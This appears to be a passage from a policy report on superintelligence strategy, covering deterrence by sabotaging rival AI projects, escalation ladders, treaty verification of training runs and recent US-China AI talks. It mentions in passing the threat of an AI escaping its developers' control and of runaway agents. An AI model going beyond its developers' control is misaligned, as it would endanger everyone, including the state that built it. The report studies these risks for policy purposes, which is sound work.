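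Rivals must also find the bid for dominance intolerable. A rival has reason to object whether or not the leading state would keep control of a superintelligence. A state that kept control could develop new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them, while an AI that escaped control would threaten everyone, including that state's allies. Promises wouldn't reassure the rival much, because a state that no longer fears outside pressure can break them. Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor AI without that rule, but he doubts that the country would accept such a strict limit.

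Rivals must also be able to disable the project. Hendrycks and Khoja think the supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years, and that a leader who tried to protect everything would fall behind. Finally, the leader must believe the threat. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" followed by little action, so Washington might mistake a real one for a bluff.

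Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to describe events correctly if the United States leads and China objects. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect a US superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its sabotage will delay the United States by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three gives his overall estimate of about 25%.

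| Outcome | Implied probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects to, but does not seriously delay the United States | 28% |
| China causes a serious delay, and the United States backs down | 25% |
| China causes a serious delay, and the United States does not back down | 17% |

The last row contains most of the paths to a major war and is not much less likely than success. The estimates are one researcher's judgements. Lowering all three by ten percentage points would reduce the chance of success to 15%, and raising them by the same amount would increase it to 39%.

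### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder, from the least to the most provocative: espionage, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI facilities, and wider hostilities. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. A rival that starts at the bottom leaves time for negotiation, and each further step shows how strongly it objects.

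They also propose ways to keep a limited attack from turning into a war. Governments would tell each other in advance which actions would provoke which responses. Companies would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill few people. States would distinguish projects that threaten others from those that only run consumer services, and would allow some inspection to show which kind they were running. Each state would also prepare the means to disable a rival's project. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening data centres in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

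This strategy would require a government to leave its most valuable technology open to attack. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a partial precedent. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, so that each remained vulnerable to the other's missiles. The United States withdrew in 2002. Under the treaty, however, each side kept the missiles it could use to retaliate. A state that exposes its data centres gains only the assurance that its rival's are exposed too, and that assurance is unreliable if the rival can secretly protect them.

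Preparing for sabotage is also risky. A government that finds hostile code in the systems that power a data centre can't easily tell whether the code is meant to stop it from gaining dominance through AI or to start a war.

### When a rival would attack

A simple rule shows what the argument depends on. A rival acts if

p × H > C

where p is the chance that the attack succeeds, H is the harm it would avoid and C is the cost of acting, including possible retaliation. Suppose that H is 100 and C is 20. The units are arbitrary, and only their ratio matters. At a 30% chance of success, the rival expects to avoid 30 units of harm for 20 and attacks. At 10% it expects to avoid only 10 and does not. It breaks even at 20%.

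The rule assumes the rival knows that the project is a bid for dominance. If it gives this only a probability q, it attacks when p × q × H > C. Secrecy affects both probabilities. Suppose an attack on an open project has a 60% chance of success, and the rival sees a 50% chance that the project is a bid for dominance. The expected benefit of attacking is 30, so it attacks. Hiding the facilities might halve the chance of success and reduce the benefit to 15, which protects the project. But if the rival takes the secrecy as evidence of a bid for dominance and raises its 50% estimate to 80%, the benefit is 24 and it attacks.

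Dispersed computing has a clearer effect. Suppose the attacker must disable every site to stop the project and has a 90% chance of disabling each one, independent of the others.

| Sites to disable | Chance of disabling all of them | Does the rival attack at a cost of 20? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Yes |
| 5 | 59% | Yes |
| 10 | 35% | Yes |
| 15 | 21% | Only just |
| 20 | 12% | No |

In reality the cost would grow with the number of sites, so the attacker would give up sooner. But losing half its sites would slow a project down, so a partial attack could still be worthwhile. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks the United States and China have already passed the point in the table where attacks stop being worthwhile. He believes neither could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.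 That is a good argument against a campaign to destroy a rival's whole AI industry, but a weaker one against an attempt to delay one training run, which may depend on a few large sites.

Fast progress can lead a rival to attack an AI project before it knows whether the project is a threat, because waiting makes an attack less likely to succeed. Suppose that stopping a real threat is worth 100 units to the rival, that any attack sets it back 20 units, and that it sees a 50% chance that the threat is real. If an attack now has a 60% chance of success, it is worth 30 minus 20, or 10 units. If progress is slow, the rival can wait until it knows the truth and attack only if the threat is real. It then gains 60 minus 20, or 40 units, half the time, so waiting is worth 20 units and the rival waits. If progress is so fast that the chance of success falls to 30% in the meantime, the later attack gains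 only 10 units. Waiting is then worth 5 units, and the rival does better to attack at once. Half of such attacks would hit projects that threatened nobody.

This bears on a disagreement in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period of doubt about what rivals have, so a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks speed itself is dangerous because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. In the example, speed helps only if the rival learns the truth before its chance of success falls, and without transparency, speed gives the rival a reason to attack on suspicion.

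The cost of acting varies even more than the other terms. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND points out that defences deter an attacker only if trying is costly. If a cyber operation costs 1 unit instead of 20, it is worthwhile under the rule at any chance of success above 1%. States should therefore expect frequent low-level sabotage of AI projects, whether or not anyone is close to superintelligence. At the top of the ladder, the cost is mostly the risk of war. If a nuclear war would cost 1,000 units, a 2% risk of one adds 20 to the cost of acting. At a 10% risk, it adds 100, and even an attack certain to succeed would bring no net gain.

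### Whether the threat would stop the bid

A rival's willingness to attack deters the leading state only if the threat makes that state give up its bid. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised this problem in a RAND commentary that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or suffers sabotage, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to give up voluntarily.

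The same kind of arithmetic applies to the leader. Suppose it values dominance at 100 units and loses K units in wasted money and damage if its bid fails, beyond the lost chance of dominance. If sabotage succeeds with probability p, the leader goes ahead when (1 − p) × 100 is greater than p × K. When sabotage has a 90% chance of success, a K of just over 11 is enough to deter the leader. At 60%, K has to exceed 67, and at 30% it has to exceed 233. But a 30% chance was enough for the rival to attack. Over a wide range, then, the rival would be right to attack and the leader would be right to carry on, so sabotage would happen without deterring the leader.

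The width of the range depends on how much the leader values dominance. If dominance is worth only 20 units to it, a K of just over 13 is enough at a 60% success rate. Such a low value is plausible if, as Delaney thinks, US voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. He also expects China to accept limits on its own AI if it is worried enough to sabotage another country's. Without such limits, the leader would be giving up its project while its attacker continued, so it would probably fight instead.

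Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The threat would make the rival spend money on protection instead of research and might steer it away from the most dangerous methods. If it carried on through several rounds of limited sabotage, other states would also know what it intended. These benefits are real, but they come only from slowing and exposing a bid. Whether they are worth the risk of war depends on how dangerous the bid is, which the rival can't be sure of.

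### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM recalls Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja say they use the parallel as a teaching aid and that their case rests on the features of AI itself. MAIM and MAD differ in most of the ways that affect stability.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
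| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | Signs that a rival is seeking dominance |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the rival succeeds |
| What has to stay secure | Each side's ability to retaliate | Each side's ability to sabotage the other |
| What has to stay exposed | Cities | AI projects |
| How long it has to last | As long as the weapons exist | Some years, until states can verify each other's conduct |

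Mazarr objects that MAIM makes striking first the policy, reversing the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this description but reject the criticism. They say critics wrongly judge MAIM as a form of retaliation, whereas an attack that stops a project succeeds even if nobody finds out who carried it out. They add that MAD has lasted although its own assumptions, such as that leaders are rational, have not always held.

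The reply is fair, but it also means that MAD's success is hardly evidence for MAIM. A closer precedent is preventive action against nuclear weapons programmes, and Hendrycks and Khoja cite US action against Iran. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of these three countries had nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking the Soviet and Chinese programmes but did not, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006 without being attacked. States have therefore tolerated weapons they feared, especially when the other side could retaliate severely.

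Preventive attacks can also backfire. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded from Iraqi sources that the 1981 bombing led Saddam Hussein to begin a determined and secret weapons programme. If a state responded in the same way to an attack on its AI project, it would move the work to hidden and dispersed sites, where rivals would find it harder to detect and stop. The parallel isn't exact, because a hidden project would have trouble obtaining enough chips. But these cases suggest that an attack should be judged by how the target responds as well as by the delay it causes.

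Covert sabotage has a better record of avoiding war. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, and no war followed, but it only delayed Iran's nuclear programme. A few months' delay could let a rival catch up with a superintelligence project that needs a year to finish, but if the project needs ten years, the rival would have to repeat the attack against an opponent who learns from each one.

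### Thresholds and false alarms

A nuclear detonation is unmistakable, but no similar event marks the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr therefore feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror," in which each side watches the other almost to the point of paranoia. Delaney adds that a state could exploit this by increasing its compute and automation in steps, each too small to justify an attack.

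Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the objection that MAIM lacks a clear red line by arguing that it has one, the intelligence recursion, and that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. US generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat. Similarly, laws that require "reasonable" conduct influence people without defining "reasonable".

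Vague limits do deter, as Delaney also accepts. But a government that suffers a blackout knows it has happened, even if it argues about the response, whereas automated research grows gradually inside private companies. A foreign intelligence agency would struggle to tell when AI's share of the work, such as the 26% that Anthropic reported, had become a recursion. The United States also has several competing companies rather than the single project assumed in MAIM. A company's commercial decision to let agents run overnight could look to Beijing like a national bid for dominance, even if the White House didn't know about it.

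*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, examines what rivals could observe. It is one of the more detailed criticisms of Hendrycks's plan, and it appeared in AI Frontiers, where Hendrycks is editor-in-chief. Chips, compute and data centres are the easiest things to watch. But in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised US officials with R1, a model that took much less money and infrastructure to build than its American competitors' models. DeepSeek's methods mattered more than its infrastructure, so a state that watches only infrastructure could miss a breakthrough. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, such a state could also mistake this for a bid for superintelligence.

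Spying more closely would help, but Arnold doubts that rivals would tolerate it. An agent who can judge how close a company is to superintelligence can probably also steal what the company knows. Both sides would also have reason to hide or misrepresent their progress. China could learn more about American progress than it reveals about its own, since its government is freer to watch its own people and American companies are easier to infiltrate. Under the decision rule, the United States would then be acting on weaker evidence than China.

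Another critic, David Abecassis, argued that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years. In the simple growth model, the whole process took about a year even in the fast case, which supports their answer, but the last doubling supports Abecassis. Rivals would therefore have to act early, when the evidence was weakest. Delaney points out that MAIM works only if progress is neither too fast for China to notice in time nor too slow for the United States to gain a lead worth attacking.

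Hendrycks and Khoja object that many of these criticisms apply to any race for superintelligence, not just MAIM. Rivals would spy, misjudge each other and consider sabotage even if MAIM had never been proposed. They have a point, and agreed warnings and remote data centres would probably make such a race less dangerous. But a published doctrine can also change behaviour. If a government announces that it will attack at signs of a recursion, its military will prepare to do so, and its rival will plan for the attack. The announcement reduces the danger only if it does more to clarify the rival's conduct than to raise tension on both sides.

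Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the RAND group's description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive". They argue that seeking total dominance is the aggression and that sabotage is self-defence. This is arguable morally but a stretch legally. The United Nations Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and many lawyers extend that to an imminent one, but training a model is neither. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials understand the stakes. Until norms change, a state that attacked first would probably have to justify itself to allies who saw only a damaged civilian data centre.

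### Whether a lead would last

The case for deterring a rival assumes that reaching superintelligence first would bring a decisive advantage. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, doubts this in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an invader's cities without first defeating its army, and he thinks superintelligence would not change that. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion. Aschenbrenner's Gulf War analogy fails for China because China has nuclear weapons and Iraq in 1991 did not.

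Fearon sets out some limits that hold for any intelligence. A superintelligence could not predict a general's decision if the general made it by tossing a coin in private. It could not rehearse a disarming strike on a rival's nuclear forces, in which thousands of things would have to go right the first time. The defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, use decoys or find other ways of delivering its weapons. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm would require factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree.

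He also notices a problem with assuming that superintelligence can do anything the laws of physics allow. If it could, no safeguard would be strong enough for a country to trust even its own government with it, so racing to build it first would make little sense.

Fearon's argument weakens the case for both racing and sabotage, though it removes neither, because it lowers the value of dominance and the harm a rival would avoid through sabotage. Better sensors or missile defences might still threaten a smaller nuclear arsenal, and he accepts that states could start a dangerous arms race to restore their deterrents. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own, so his argument doesn't address one of MAIM's two reasons for sabotage, the fear that a rival would lose control of its project.

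Other critics doubt that the race has a finishing line. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach different fields at different times, so that neither side ever gains everything at once. Delaney takes the possibility of a decisive advantage more seriously, but agrees that there is no threshold at which being a week ahead brings supremacy, and thinks the size of the gap is what matters. Wildeford doubts that one country could pull far enough ahead, given that the United States and China were probably only months apart, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an essay written with Delaney. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper, that countries that lose the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if they are even modestly better at withstanding accidents, misuse and disruption.

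Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an enormous gap. In the growth model, this depends on r, the ratio that determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose two countries go through the same process a year apart, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months. The leader then starts one doubling ahead. If r is 1.25, the rival has completed about seven doublings when the leader completes its tenth. The leader is still a year ahead, but its advantage in software efficiency has grown from a factor of two to a factor of eight. If r is 0.8, the leader is only about a fifth of a doubling ahead when it completes its tenth. Published estimates of r are consistent with both outcomes, so nobody can yet say whether a small lead would grow or fade. Theft of the leader's model weights would shorten the lead in either case.

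The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but it failed to keep the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe or to stop it from building a bomb. The United States had few bombs at first and chose not to use them on its rival. A superintelligence might give its owner more options, including ways to sabotage other projects without killing anyone, so the nuclear case shows only that being first need not lead to lasting control.

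Leaders' beliefs about AI could matter more than whether those beliefs are correct. Mueller stresses that a state may attack because it thinks its rival is about to become invincible, even if that is technically impossible. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a series of exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive responses, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. The participants risked nothing, so their choices are weak evidence of what a president would do. But they support Mueller's point that the same event can lead to different advice depending on a belief nobody can test in time.

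Chinese leaders may not hold that belief. Mazarr says most reports suggest that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and give as much weight to using AI as to having the best model. Mueller thinks Beijing might be content to let the Americans get there first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. If China planned this, it would be relying on US companies' research and would have no reason to sabotage them, so the United States would face espionage but not MAIM.

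### Staying exposed or becoming resilient

Critics at RAND propose reducing vulnerability instead of deliberately maintaining it. Under Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Above all, they would make their data centres, infrastructure and societies hard to cripple. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster however the AI race turns out, rather than to win the race or slow it.

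Resilience helps against accidents and terrorists as well as states. It is expensive, though, and Mueller warns that a state pays most of the cost in advance and that an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. A deeper problem is that resilience conflicts with MAIM, because hardened data centres protect a reckless project as well as they protect an ordinary AI industry from a nervous rival. If both countries made their facilities invulnerable and one then began a recursion it could not control, the other could not stop it short of war.

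The choice therefore depends on whether a government is more afraid of attacking a harmless project or of failing to stop a dangerous one. Delaney argues that a government that prefers MAIM should leave rivals some access to AI companies' secrets and keep plans ready for halting a foreign project, while one that prefers to race should harden data centres, spread out training and threaten severe retaliation for any sabotage. He thinks both should fund research on controlling AI and on verifying what a rival is doing.

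## Agreements to slow or jointly supervise development

Governments that could check each other's AI projects could agree to slow down, or to build the most dangerous systems together, instead of racing or sabotaging each other. No states have signed an agreement of this kind, so the evidence comes from older arms treaties, research on how inspectors might monitor chips, and talks between the United States and China. The treaties show how rivals have checked each other's promises about weapons, but they are a weaker guide to AI, because it improves during negotiations and its owners can copy it in minutes.

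### From a ban to a joint project

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The statement is very short and doesn't specify who would judge the consensus or enforce the ban.

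The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, drafted a treaty to fill those gaps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft would forbid any training run above 10^24 operations, a limit less than a hundredth the size of the largest runs of 2025. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it at a declared and monitored site. People could keep using today's AI.

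The draft would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, because a limit on computing becomes less effective as software improves. If software efficiency keeps tripling each year, then in five years a training run at the limit would match a run that uses about 240 times as much computing today, which is comparable to the largest runs of 2025. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a milder treaty that would let developers exceed a computing threshold if they accepted audits, and would let auditors halt a project.

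Pacing means slowing development only when AI reaches a stated level of capability. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, counts more than 1,300 signatories and identifies three claims in the letter: companies are close to fully automating their research, this would be dangerous, and having the option to pace is a good response.

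The institute's own staff accept only part of this. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues think there is good evidence of rapid progress towards automated research but are less sure how much it would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. If pacing became necessary, they would have the government specify thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that passed a threshold would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain pacing would do more good than harm, so they recommend preparations that would be worth having anyway, such as public reporting and research on verification.

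In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026), Anthropic committed to having the evaluators whatever its competitors did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Coordination on pace is harder because competitors that agree to hold back a product could break competition law, and they would still worry about companies abroad.

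*Superintelligence Strategy* ends by proposing joint development. Once deterrence has removed the pressure to rush, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to carry out the intelligence recursion slowly under multilateral supervision, with little tolerance for risk and a negotiated division of the benefits. But this would need at least as much verification as the moratorium they reject, because each state would have to be sure that no other was secretly running a faster project.

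Alexandr Wang, one of the paper's three authors, is now Meta's chief AI officer. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he wrote on 22 November 2026 that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field. If he is right, supervised development could delay a loss of control without preventing it.

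### A missile treaty and a germ-weapons treaty

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. American inspectors also kept a permanent post at the gates of the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk.

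The factory still made a legal long-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. The inspectors therefore X-rayed canisters leaving the factory, which showed enough to tell the two missiles apart without revealing the rest of the design. The right to inspect ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned missile after inspections ended, and left the treaty in 2019.

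Unlike the INF Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 failed to constrain the Soviet Union. It bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons but includes no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme, employing tens of thousands of people, many at institutes that posed as civilian drug research centres. Western governments grasped the scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected in 1989. Negotiators later spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial secrets without catching cheats.

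Advanced chips are like missiles in that they come from a few factories and inspectors can count them. AI research is more like work on biological weapons, because a small team can do it in an ordinary building and dangerous work looks much like harmless work. An agreement that limits chips therefore has a better precedent than one that limits research, but a limit on chips won't be enough for long because software is improving.

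### How inspectors would check an agreement

Verification would start with each country declaring its AI chips by serial number and location. Inspectors would compare the declarations with the sales and production records of the few companies that make the chips. Even small gaps in the records would matter. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. If a country had bought ten million H100s and nobody could account for 2% of them, the missing 200,000 could complete a training run of 10^27 operations, larger than any known run of 2025, in about five months. Technology that lets chips report their own location could reduce such gaps.

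Inspectors would then visit the declared data centres to count the chips, seal the racks and install cameras. They would also check the cables, because chips need very fast connections to train a large model together. Satellites and electricity records would help find undeclared sites, at least large ones. Finishing a training run of 10^27 operations in six months would take about 160,000 H100 chips and about 220 megawatts, enough power for a city. A run of 10^24 operations in the same time would take only 160 chips and about as much power as a large supermarket. The violations easiest to hide are therefore also the least dangerous, until better software makes small runs more powerful.

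Inspectors can't tell what chips are being used for just by counting them, so Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights stored in its memory, in a form that inspectors could retrieve later. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether they led from one snapshot to the next.

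Spot checks like these could be surprisingly cheap. If a share s of a data centre's work breaks the rules and inspectors repeat n randomly chosen pieces, their chance of finding a violation is

1 − (1 − s)^n

A data centre with 100,000 H100s performs about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year, so a secret run of 10^24 would be less than a thousandth of its work. For a 95% chance of catching it, inspectors would need about 3,800 checks a year, or ten a day. This assumes that the records cover everything the chips do and that every check of a false record exposes it. Engineers can't yet guarantee either. Chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so repeating an honestly recorded computation may not give exactly the same result, and a cheat could try to pass off a false record as a rounding difference. Companies would also refuse to show their weights to a foreign inspector. The two sides would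 need a computer they both trusted, which revealed only whether a record was true, much as the X-ray machine at Votkinsk revealed only which missile was in the canister.

Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers could reveal what inspectors missed. A large secret project needs hundreds of skilled people, and any of them might talk, as Pasechnik did. But he defected about 15 years after the Soviet programme began to expand, which would be far too late for AI. Fist and colleagues want Congress to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. Whistleblowers at Chinese companies would take a much greater risk by speaking to foreigners, so whistleblowing would be better at exposing secret projects in the United States than in China.

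| Method | What it can reveal | State of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations compared with sales and production records | How many chips a country has | Usable now, but there is no shared register and older records have gaps |
| Visits, seals and cameras | Whether declared chips are in place | In use for nuclear material, but untried between rivals' AI data centres |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large undeclared sites | Usable now, but weak against small sites |
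| Reports signed by the chip itself | Which software a chip is running | On sale in some chips, but researchers have defeated similar protections when they had the hardware in hand |
| Monitoring devices on network cables | Whether chips are training a large model together | Still research |
| Repeating recorded work | Whether a developer's account of a run is true | Still research at the scale of a large data centre |
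| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Secret sites and false records | Usable now, but slow and unpredictable |

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND concluded that states could eventually rely on six largely independent ways to verify compliance, based on chip security, separate monitoring devices and people. A state would have to defeat all of them to cheat. They warned that nobody has yet built or stress-tested some of the technology. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* fairly describes the aim of such tools as letting both countries pace AI without naively trusting each other, but today's tools could support only part of such an agreement.

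The milder proposals are harder to verify. A ban on large training runs depends mostly on counting chips, which inspectors could start doing soon. Pacing would leave the chips running but restrict some of their uses, so inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden research from customer service or safety work on the same machines. The thresholds would also be hard to verify. One candidate is the share of research that AI does, but a rival government would be unlikely to accept a figure such as Anthropic's 26%, which rests on ratings by the company's own models. Amodei's resident evaluators could supply a more credible figure if someone other than the company chose them. Members of a joint project could easily monitor it from the inside, but they would still need to search for secret projects elsewhere.

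### Whether states would accept limits

The standard objection is that states will not give up capabilities they want when they cannot verify that their rivals are doing the same. Hendrycks and colleagues use it against a moratorium, and the Soviet biological weapons programme is good evidence for it. The armed forces of both countries want better AI, and an unlimited right to inspect would expose military and commercial secrets.

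Supporters of an agreement can answer that both superpowers gave up missiles their generals wanted. This precedent makes their case look somewhat stronger than it is, because each side kept long-range missiles that could hit many of the same targets, and superintelligence has no such substitute. But nobody has superintelligence yet, and it is easier for a country to agree not to build a weapon than to give up one it already has. As with the decision to race, much depends on how dangerous leaders think their own project is.

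Verification can also be imperfect, as long as inspectors find serious violations early enough for others to respond. The time available could be short. MIRI's draft would allow a data centre with 100,000 H100s to keep serving customers. If its owner expelled the inspectors, those chips could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in a month. The other parties would have that month to impose sanctions, restart their own training or attempt sabotage. The INF Treaty left much more time, because a country that had destroyed its missiles would have had to build new ones. Sealing some of the chips in storage would give the other parties more time, but those chips could no longer serve customers.

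Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but they admit that the political will does not exist and that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective. Political will usually takes time to build, and the agreement could lose effectiveness in the meantime. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes institutions modelled on the nuclear inspectorate and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and estimates that creating them may take years or decades. These institutions would arrive too late if automated research compressed years of progress into months.

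The US government rejects a slowdown for strategic reasons. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, told CNBC on 12 October that there was "no magical kill switch" and that adversaries would keep advancing the technology if the United States slowed down, according to the news site MeriTalk. At the November summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said the technology had some bad elements and needed watching.

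Kupor's argument is strong against the United States slowing down alone, but it doesn't refute a reciprocal agreement, in which the United States would slow down only while China verifiably did so too. The July letter asked for tools that would make such an agreement possible. Kupor could reasonably reply that the tools are unfinished, but that is a reason to pay for the research, which would not slow any American company. Fist and colleagues recommend such research on these grounds.

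Bargaining may be a bigger obstacle than verification. A freeze on chips would preserve the American lead in computing, so China would probably demand something in return. The United States might see no reason to stop while it is ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Fist and colleagues want to extend the US lead to gain time and negotiating leverage. That could work, but export controls also give Beijing a reason to think any American proposal is meant to hold it back.

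### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed, as The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* notes. Official talks on AI lapsed that year and resumed only in May 2026, according to the Indian news agency IANS. That month Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, China's foreign ministry said in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

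The two governments have sometimes wanted different things from these talks. At their only official round of AI talks before 2026, held in Geneva in May 2024, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and concentrated on security and the governance of the technology. China treated the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like past climate dialogues, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. On 20 September 2026, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI alongside trade during economic consultations in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

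Trump and Xi met at the White House four days later. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, which announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that China's State Council confirmed both in nearly the same words, but used "AI" throughout. Neither commitment limits what a company or government may build, and neither includes inspections.

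On 10 November Bessent said that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would help the two governments coordinate the pace of development, because they can't apply the same threshold if they measure capability differently.

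Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The Korea Times had understood the promised exchange to be this meeting, and by early December there was no public sign of a separate session of the dialogue. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Days earlier, the United States had tightened its chip controls, and China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures.

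The most specific result became public the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This covers far more than the nuclear promise of 2024, but it is less firm. VOA points out that it appears in no written statement from the talks. The governments have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they still have to decide what counts as a major action and how much human participation is enough, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes. For example, an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved in some sense. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless their governments set clear limits.

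The incident channel may be more useful, because a quick explanation could stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway AI agent for an attack. Its details were still unsettled on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian report that said decisions were expected within days. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The governments still have to make public what counts as a serious incident, who must report it and how soon. Without such rules, each government will share only what it chooses to about incidents involving its own companies and armed forces.

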